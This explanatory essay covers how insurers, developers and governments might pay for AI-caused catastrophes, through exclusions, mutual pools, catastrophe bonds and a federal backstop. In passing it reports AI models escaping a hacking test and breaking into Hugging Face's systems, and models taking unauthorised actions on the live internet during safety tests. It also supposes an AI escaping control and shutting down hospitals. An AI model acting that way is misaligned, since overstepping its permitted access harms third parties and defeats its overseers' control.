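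On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) warned that advanced AI without adequate safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). Anthropic also told investors that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026), and that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026).

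Companies list every serious risk in a prospectus partly so that shareholders can't later sue them for hiding it, so the warning in Anthropic's IPO filing does not mean that the company expects a catastrophe. The warning is better evidence about what insurance will cover, because Anthropic has bought policies and knows their limits. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026), Anthropic also discloses that its directors' and officers' insurance has become more expensive and that it has promised some indemnities with no upper limit.

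Most of a developer's customers get far less than an unlimited indemnity. OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business customer to the fees paid in the previous 12 months, and CSIS says Anthropic and other developers have similar terms. The main exception is intellectual property, where developers often agree to cover their customers' losses. If the retailer paid $50,000 a year for its chatbot, it could recover at most $50,000 of the injured customer's $2 million from the developer. If its own policy included CG 40 47, it would have to pay the other $1.95 million itself.

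OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up captives. A captive would let either company set money aside for claims in an orderly way, but most of that money would still be the company's own.

### Would the exclusions slow the use of AI?

In its September 2026 report, CSIS argues that businesses often can't carry out an activity without insurance, because their customers and lenders ask for proof of cover. Widespread exclusions would therefore act like a ban, though no legislature had voted for one, and small firms would suffer most. CSIS contrasts this with China, where four government agencies published guidelines in March 2026 that name AI as a priority for specialised insurance.

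This is a prediction about future renewals, since CSIS accepts that most current policies still cover AI. Earlier cases give it limited support. In 2002, American banks mostly kept lending to businesses without terrorism cover, and restaurants and hotels operated for years with virus exclusions that many had not noticed. In the Lloyd's Market Association survey, 86% of underwriters expected their customers to use more AI over the next two to three years. Exclusions are more likely to slow adoption where a contract requires cover, such as when a hospital asks the supplier of a diagnostic tool for proof of insurance. Elsewhere, companies may keep using AI without insurance, and the people they harm could then go uncompensated.

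CSIS makes four proposals:

- The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would run a database of AI incidents. Companies could report most incidents anonymously, as pilots report near misses, but would have to report severe ones in healthcare and critical infrastructure.
- State and federal officials would agree on how broad AI exclusions should be, map the gaps they leave, and set a deadline for insurers to state whether each kind of policy covers AI.
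- Congress would prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses, to sit above money from insurers and the AI industry.
- Governments would license independent organisations to check AI systems against agreed safety standards.

The database would help most with routine harms, because a few years of reports could show how often chatbots injure people or give costly advice. It would help less with a fault that hits thousands of companies, for the same reason that Florida's insurers could learn little about Hurricane Andrew from thirty years of claims. The deadline would probably cause more exclusions at first, as CSIS acknowledges, but businesses would learn about gaps in their coverage before they had a claim.

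The nonprofit Fathom devised the fourth proposal and sponsored the CSIS research. Connecticut has passed a version that lets the state license up to five checking organisations from July 2027. A successful check will count as evidence in a lawsuit. An Ohio bill goes much further. Courts would presume that the company behind a verified system is not liable for the kinds of harm the check covered, unless the plaintiff has clear and convincing evidence of serious misconduct, such as hiding a known danger. That would make AI easier to insure partly by leaving victims with more of the loss.

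### The case for letting insurers exclude AI

Exclusions may also lead to a proper market for AI insurance. Trout, who works for AIUC and so stands to gain from exclusions, writes that they create opportunities for other companies to fill the gaps. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted". They pointed out that insurers were already paying some AI claims under existing policies, and expected a dedicated market to develop, as one had for cyber attacks.

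Even without an AI exclusion, an ordinary business policy may not cover losses caused by AI. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims that its social media products were addictive. The insurers did not need an AI exclusion to win. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Security specialists who reviewed the incident advised companies to check how their policies define a "user", because a policy that defines it as an employee or contractor may not cover what an AI agent does on its own. Verisk had already confirmed that it was working on exclusions for such agents.

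Cyber insurance is the best precedent for the optimists, but it took about 20 years to grow from narrow policies with low limits into a large market. AI insurance may develop faster, because insurers can copy the cyber example and several specialists already sell it. Insurers in a much larger market could still exclude the worst losses, as cyber insurers exclude the most damaging state attacks. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who have studied the cyber market, say its insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and did little to improve their customers' security. Similar competition would make AI cover cheaper and easier to find, but would give insurers less reason to insist on the kind of testing AIUC requires.

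## Who could cover a catastrophe caused by AI

Specialist AI insurers offer at most about $50 million to one customer. A disaster costing $100 billion would be 2,000 times as large, and the company that caused it might not be able to pay either. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic raised $81 billion in November 2026, in the largest initial public offering on record. Even if it had set aside all of that money for claims, the money would have fallen $19 billion short of the cost of such a disaster.

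### Which conditions for withdrawal AI meets

AI clearly meets one condition, accumulation risk. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. If they had equal shares, a fault at one could reach more than a quarter of all deployments. Most faults would harm only some of that company's users, so the risk is less extreme than a flood that destroys every insured house. But an insurer can't easily tell in advance which faults would stay small.

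There are too few AI developers to pool the risk among them. Suppose five companies each have a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a disaster. An insurer that covers all five can expect about one disaster in 200 years, and it has premiums from only five customers to pay for it.

AI also changes faster than insurers can learn from claims. Trout and colleagues say that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, or eightfold in a year, while claims data can take a year or more to affect prices. War insurers in the Gulf coped with fast change by selling cover for a few days at a time, so fast change is a better reason to shorten contracts than to refuse to sell them.

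Experts disagree widely about how likely an AI catastrophe is. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) mentions an Anthropic researcher who put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%, while other researchers think the danger is negligible. An insurer would also need to know what period such odds cover. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI development doesn't have a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do. If he is right, an estimate can go out of date whenever a developer changes its safeguards, but an insurer could also lower the premium when a developer improves them.

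Finally, an AI disaster could reduce the value of insurers' investments just as the claims arrived. According to Trout and colleagues, AI-related companies have accounted for about three-quarters of the returns since ChatGPT's launch on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Suppose an insurer has $10 billion of capital, owns $6 billion of shares and receives $1 billion of AI claims. If its shares also fall by 30%, it loses another $1.8 billion, bringing the total loss to 28% of its capital. Hurricanes rarely cause this second loss because they seldom move the whole stock market.

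### Three sizes of loss

Private insurers could probably pay for an AI disaster costing a few billion dollars. Trout and colleagues expect losses in the low tens of billions to strain the private market without exceeding its capacity. They also think a single company could buy billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. This is optimistic, because today's highest limits would have to grow twentyfold to reach even $1 billion.

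Governments would probably provide most of the money for losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Such losses could result from the collapse of critical infrastructure, a biological attack carried out with AI's help, or the loss of human control over advanced AI systems. Some of these disasters could cost far more. By one estimate, COVID-19 caused over $10 trillion in direct health-related losses in the United States alone.

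The indirect losses could also exceed the claims. According to the same report, a disaster with $100 billion of direct damage could cost the American economy several trillion dollars over five years if insurers withdrew, businesses stopped adopting AI and investors pulled out. This worst-case scenario draws on studies of cyber catastrophes and on the aftermath of 11 September 2001. Liability insurance would cover little of the lost output, so even victims with full cover would still face a recession.

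Human extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive a claim. Trout points out that governments are no better able to cover this risk than companies. Insurance could help only beforehand, by making developers more careful. Trout and colleagues suggest that covering smaller disasters with the same causes might do this. For example, an insurer that had to pay when an AI system escaped its developer's control and shut down hospitals would have a reason to insist on better safeguards.

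### What $100 billion of cover would cost

The premium formula gives a rough price for a loss that is very large but still payable. The following numbers are illustrative, not an estimate of the risk. Suppose five developers together want cover for one $100 billion disaster with a 0.5% chance of happening each year. Suppose also that capital costs 10% a year and the insurer holds enough money to pay in full.

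The expected loss is $0.5 billion a year. The insurer needs another $99.5 billion of capital, which costs $9.95 billion a year. The annual premium is about $10.5 billion, or $2.1 billion from each developer.

The largest developers could afford the $2.1 billion premium, which is 3.5% of $60 billion, roughly the yearly revenue of the biggest ones now. Small developers could not pay it. The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) proposes rules that would apply to developers with as little as $500 million of yearly AI revenue, and the premium would be about four times that amount. The developers would therefore have to divide the premium by size or by risk.

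Raising the $100 billion to cover an AI disaster is harder than paying the premium. Brokers put the capital of the world's reinsurers at more than $700 billion in 2025, so a $100 billion loss could use up about a seventh of it. That capital already backs hurricane, earthquake and many other policies. If reinsurers were willing to risk 5% of it on a single AI event, they could supply about $35 billion, which is close to the limit of private capacity that Trout and colleagues describe.

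Changing the probability makes surprisingly little difference to the price:

| Yearly chance of the disaster | Expected loss | Total premium | Premium for each of five developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.1 billion | $10.1 billion | $2.0 billion |
| 0.5% | $0.5 billion | $10.5 billion | $2.1 billion |
| 2% | $2 billion | $11.8 billion | $2.4 billion |
| 10% | $10 billion | $19 billion | $3.8 billion |

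The chance of disaster rises a hundredfold down the table, but the premium less than doubles, because most of it pays for capital that the insurer needs whatever the probability. If investors wanted a return of 20% a year instead of 10%, the premium at a 0.5% chance of disaster would be $20.4 billion, more than the premium at a 10% chance with the lower return. Disagreement about the probability therefore matters mainly if it makes investors demand a higher return or refuse to take part, which it may well do.

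Developers might also decline to buy the cover. A company with $30 billion of assets can lose only $30 billion, even if it owes $100 billion. Cover for the other $70 billion would protect its victims, and the company has little financial reason to pay for that.

### Could developers insure one another?

Trout and colleagues propose a mutual insurer, owned by the developers of the most capable models, that would cover its members against catastrophe. It would fund safety research and set standards, much as the nuclear operators' mutual does, and ordinary insurers would help it price the risk. The report's 37 authors include Trout, whose company sells AI insurance, and staff of Anthropic and OpenAI, though not all of the authors endorse every claim.

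A mutual has no outside shareholders, so it could save the money that an ordinary insurer would pay them. If five developers together put in $10.5 billion a year and no disaster happened, the fund would reach $100 billion in just under ten years, even without interest. If the chance of a disaster were 0.5% a year, there would be about a 5% chance of one before the fund was full. Until then, members would have to promise to cover any shortfall, as reactor owners do under the Price-Anderson Act. At the start, each developer would have to promise $20 billion, compared with $158 million for each of the 95 reactors.

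Those promises would be least reliable after a disaster, when investors might be abandoning every AI company at once. Inspection would also be harder, because AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely, while American electric utilities mostly serve separate regions and lose little by letting each other see their plants. The mutual would need inspectors who could see one member's secrets without passing them to another.

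The law could also make developers share the cost. Benjamin Gil Friedman's *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025) proposes that the rest of the industry should pay what a bankrupt developer cannot. If one of five developers had $30 billion of assets and caused $100 billion of damage, the other four would owe $17.5 billion each. This would give developers a strong reason to watch each other. But a careless developer could ruin a careful one that had no power to inspect or stop it, so the liability would be fairer if developers also belonged to a mutual that could inspect and stop its members.

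### Compulsory cover

Developers have too little reason to buy insurance that would compensate their victims, so some researchers want the law to require it. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout calls for a mandate that is "narrow, deep and restrictive". It would cover only catastrophes, since companies already have a reason to avoid routine harms, which lose them customers. Developers could not meet the requirement with a captive insurer that covers only its parent, since such an insurer would be unlikely to challenge the parent's judgement of the risk.

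Trout wants the mandate to lead to one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual. Competing insurers have less reason to fund safety research because their rivals benefit from it too. A single insurer would keep more of the benefit, but it could overcharge customers who had nowhere else to go. A mutual reduces that danger because its customers own it.

His earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, sets out the liability this insurance would cover. Developers would be strictly liable, so victims would not have to prove that a company was careless. They would also be exclusively liable, as reactor operators are under the Price-Anderson Act. Trout would cap the liability, partly because he thinks a cap much above $200 billion would make companies do less rather than take more care. People who think developers are moving too fast may see that slowdown as a reason for a higher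 cap.

Trout also expects the most successful developers to be those that most underestimate the danger, which economists call the winner's curse. A compulsory premium would make them pay for the risk every year, whatever their founders believed.

Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, has also called for compulsory liability insurance like that required of nuclear operators. CSIS objects that regulators know where every reactor is, while businesses have built AI models into millions of processes. This is a weak objection to requiring developers to insure, since they are few and easy to identify. It is a stronger objection when applied to paying claims, because an insurer would have to decide which of many scattered losses belonged to the same disaster.

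A law can make developers buy insurance, but it can't easily make insurers sell it, as California found after the Northridge earthquake. If nobody offered $100 billion of AI cover, requiring that amount would effectively ban building new models. Lawmakers who didn't want a ban would have to start with a lower requirement or have the government provide some of the cover.

### Layers of cover and the government's share

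Trout and colleagues propose that ordinary insurers pay first, then the industry, then the government. CSIS, which supports the idea, interprets their plan as involving about $500 million from insurers and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. If the pool held $20 billion, the government would pay $79.5 billion of a $100 billion loss.

Catastrophe bonds could add to the private layers. At the long-run price of 2.69 times the expected loss, bonds covering $100 billion at a 0.5% yearly chance would cost about $1.3 billion a year. At the 9.1 times that investors asked of USAA in 1997, they would cost about $4.6 billion. Both figures are well below $10.5 billion, partly because bondholders also earn interest on the money they set aside. But insurers placed only a little over $1.3 billion of cyber catastrophe bonds in 2025, so $100 billion would be far more than this market has ever raised.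 Investors like catastrophe bonds partly because hurricanes do not usually coincide with a stock market crash, but an AI disaster might cause one.

Some researchers hope that bond prices would show what investors collectively think of the risk. Trout and colleagues doubt that bonds could do this cheaply, because developers know much more than investors and somebody would still have to assess the models before the bonds were sold.

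The government's layer of cover could encourage carelessness. Suppose a precaution costs a developer $300 million a year and halves the annual chance of a $100 billion disaster, from 1% to 0.5%. It prevents $500 million of expected damage a year, so it is worth buying. But if the developer's share of the loss is only $4 billion, a fifth of the industry's $20 billion, the precaution saves it $20 million a year in expected claims. The developer would have other reasons to avoid a disaster, such as keeping its business, but the cover would give it very little reason to buy the precaution.

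Refusing to create a backstop would not remove this problem. Governments can't credibly promise to leave victims without help or to let a critical industry collapse, so developers may already expect a rescue. Trout argues that the government might as well charge for the protection in advance. In return for the protection, it could also require, for example, better security or more openness about risks. Trout and colleagues add that the government could give insurers summary results from its classified tests of AI models, which no private company could produce.

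A fee would reduce moral hazard only if it fell when a developer became safer. The right fee would also be hard to set. If the government has a 0.5% chance each year of losing its whole $79.5 billion layer, its expected loss is about $400 million a year, but a private reinsurer with a 10% cost of capital would need to charge about $8.3 billion a year. A government that charged $400 million would cover its expected costs but still give developers cover they could not buy elsewhere even at many times the price.

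Trout and colleagues prefer the nuclear model to the terrorism backstop, which they call a "straight subsidy" and link to moral hazard. That description leaves out the surcharge on all business policyholders that repays the Treasury after all but the largest attacks. A similar surcharge for AI would be fairer if only developers paid it, but enough of them would have to stay in business to do so.

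CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop but wait for better data on AI incidents before setting its terms. It says a backstop that never paid out would cost nothing, though the public would still carry the risk, as it does with nuclear power. Waiting is also risky, because a disaster might come before the data. CSIS is more persuasive when it argues that the law should define in advance what kind of model failure triggers the backstop, how large the losses must be and which official decides, so that victims do not spend years in court as Merck and its insurers did over NotPetya.

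### Charging for losses that nobody could pay

The proposals described so far are meant to pay victims, but two others are meant to make developers more careful about disasters too large for anyone to pay for.

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout proposes a compulsory government indemnity program that developers would pay into each time they trained a very large model. A government agency would estimate the harm from various disasters, and a survey of experts, including the developers, would supply the probabilities. Developers would gain from giving low estimates, so the survey would use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which is designed to reward honest answers.

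Each expert would give an answer and predict how the others would answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than the experts predicted. If experts expected 10% of their colleagues to choose "1 in 100" and 30% did, everyone who chose it would earn more. In theory, each expert does best by answering honestly, as long as most of the others do too. Trout would also exclude a developer's own answers when calculating that developer's fee, and fine experts who colluded.

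The fees could pay for safety research. The government would add to developers' own contributions and give more to projects with many backers. Under quadratic funding, the usual formula, a project that received $4 million from one developer would get nothing extra from the government, while one that received $1 million from each of four developers would have its total raised to $16 million.

Even if the survey works perfectly, it only reveals what experts believe, and they may all be wrong. Their disagreement would also affect the fee much more, proportionally, than it affects a private insurer's premium. A fee equal to the expected loss from a $100 billion disaster would be $100 million a year at a 0.1% chance and $10 billion at a 10% chance, while the private premium would rise only from $10.1 billion to $19 billion. Trout accepts that the method needs more testing.

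Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, would use the courts instead. When an AI system caused a small harm that could have been a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages for the risk the developer had taken. If a system did $10 million of damage and the jury decided that there had been a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $100 billion disaster, the jury could add $100 million. The developer would then pay for the catastrophic risk while it still had the money.

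Trout objects that punitive damages have never worked this way and might be unconstitutional, that suitable near misses might be rare, that juries' estimates would vary wildly, and that companies might find it safer to spend money on lawyers than on safety. Recent events weaken the objection about near misses. According to CSIS, the British government's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs. The objection about juries is harder to answer. Nothing in the record of such an incident shows whether the chance of catastrophe was one in a thousand or one in a million, and in this example that difference would change the punitive damages from $100 million to $100,000.

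Such unpredictable awards would also be hard to insure, so some scholars want to limit or abolish punitive damages for AI disasters. They give less weight than Weil does to deterring developers and more to making sure that insurers will cover the compensation.

### Would insurers make AI safer?

Many of these plans rely on insurers to make developers more careful, but the record of cyber insurance suggests that insurers might not do this. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff conclude in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that cyber insurers asked shallow questions about security and enforced their requirements inconsistently. Insurers also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably helped finance further attacks.

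CSIS replies that cyber insurers could not do better because they could not see inside their customers' systems, did not share enough data, and never agreed on standards that an auditor could check. Its proposals for AI would fix all three problems. Schwarcz and Wolff also want regulators to require standard data on AI incidents, so the two sides partly agree on the remedy. But better information would not by itself stop insurers from competing for customers by requiring less of them.

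Trout has a stronger reply for catastrophic cover. A single insurer or pool could be strict without losing customers if they were required to buy from it. It would also have only a few companies to inspect, with enough money at stake in each to justify sending specialist engineers, as nuclear insurers do. This argument doesn't apply to the thousands of ordinary businesses that use AI, and insurers will probably compete for those customers much as they did in cyber insurance.

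Insurers have improved safety in other fields, but often by studying many small losses. Trout and colleagues cite a project that analysed malpractice claims against anaesthetists and helped reduce deaths and premiums. Insurers will have no such collection of AI catastrophes to study. Trout and colleagues also concede that insurers can do little about criminals who misuse AI, just as they could do little about ransomware gangs.

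Insurers might rely on outside organisations to check AI systems. Weil warns that developers who choose and pay their own checkers will look for lenient ones, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the financial crisis of 2007–08. CSIS answers that the state would license the checkers and that an insurer would still have its own money at risk. But licensed checkers would still have an incentive to please the developers who pay them. Anthropic's framework suggests that government agencies could rate checkers and assign the best ones to developers at random, which would address this incentive more directly.

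### Would the cover survive the first disaster?

Most business insurance lasts a year. After an AI disaster, insurers could pay the claims they owed and then exclude AI at the next renewal, leaving developers and their customers without cover when another disaster might look more likely than ever.

Some policies would not pay even the victims of the first disaster if those victims sued too late. Testudo's AI cover is "claims-made", so it covers only claims brought while the policy is in force. If a faulty model harmed people this year and some sued two years later, the policy might have ended. An "occurrence" policy pays for harm that happens during its term, whenever the victim sues. It protects victims better, but the insurer must hold capital against claims for much longer.

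Developers could ask for a policy of five or ten years that the insurer can't cancel. If the policy pays up to $100 billion in total, the first disaster could use that up and leave nothing for a second. If it pays up to $100 billion for each disaster, the insurer may need $200 billion to survive two, and the premium nearly doubles. An insurer that underestimated the risk also couldn't get out of the policy for years. For that reason, few insurers would sell one for a technology that changes every few months.

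A compromise would be to agree in advance on how the price can rise instead of fixing the price itself, much as war policies in the Gulf did. An AI policy could let the insurer raise the price after a disaster but oblige it to renew, up to an agreed maximum price. If the perceived chance of another $100 billion loss rose from 0.5% to 10% and investors wanted a 20% return instead of 10%, the premium would rise from $10.5 billion to $28 billion. A maximum below $28 billion would force the insurer to sell at a loss, while a much higher one might let it charge so much that it was in effect refusing to renew.

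Neither kind of contract helps if the insurer has run out of money. A fund that developers had paid into beforehand could pay the first claims without waiting for new capital, but it would then need refilling. A government can borrow immediately after a disaster and promise cover for the next one, so a public backstop is the most likely of these arrangements to survive. But it depends on political support, and the terrorism backstop has already lapsed once. The Price-Anderson Act, by contrast, now runs until 2065, according to CSIS. An AI backstop that lasted decades would be more dependable, but it would commit taxpayers to a risk that nobody can yet measure.

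### What legislators and AI companies have proposed

By December 2026, the leading American proposals dealt mostly with preventing a catastrophe and much less with who would pay for one.

Anthropic's framework, published in June, would require developers to test their models for catastrophic risks, hire independent evaluators and report serious incidents. Penalties for breaking the rules would rise with a company's worldwide revenue. Victims would keep their existing right to sue under state law, and following federal rules would not give a developer immunity or even a presumption in its favour. Developers would therefore remain responsible for the harm they cause, but the framework does not include insurance among their obligations or otherwise ensure that they can pay for that harm.

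In October, Anthropic was circulating a draft bill in Congress that a spokesperson said was based on the framework. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion of damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, but they could still choose an evaluator with a reputation for leniency. The bill would also override some state AI laws.

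Amodei went further on 30 November, calling for compulsory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and for blocking the training or release of models whose safeguards were inadequate for their abilities, Ortutay reports. Anthropic also delayed training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve its safety. If such measures work, they reduce the expected loss, but the table above suggests that a lower probability of disaster alone would not make $100 billion of cover much cheaper.

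US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. Large developers would have to hire a licensed checking organisation every six months and could face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. These fines may deter developers, but they wouldn't compensate victims. The draft would also override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models.

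California's Senate Bill 813, like the Ohio bill described earlier, would protect AI developers from some liability if a licensed private body had certified their system. Anthropic opposes this kind of protection in its framework.

In 2025 the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have set special liability rules for AI. The EU's revised law on defective products now covers software and AI systems, but CSIS expects most victims to keep relying on national law, under which they may still have to prove that somebody was at fault.
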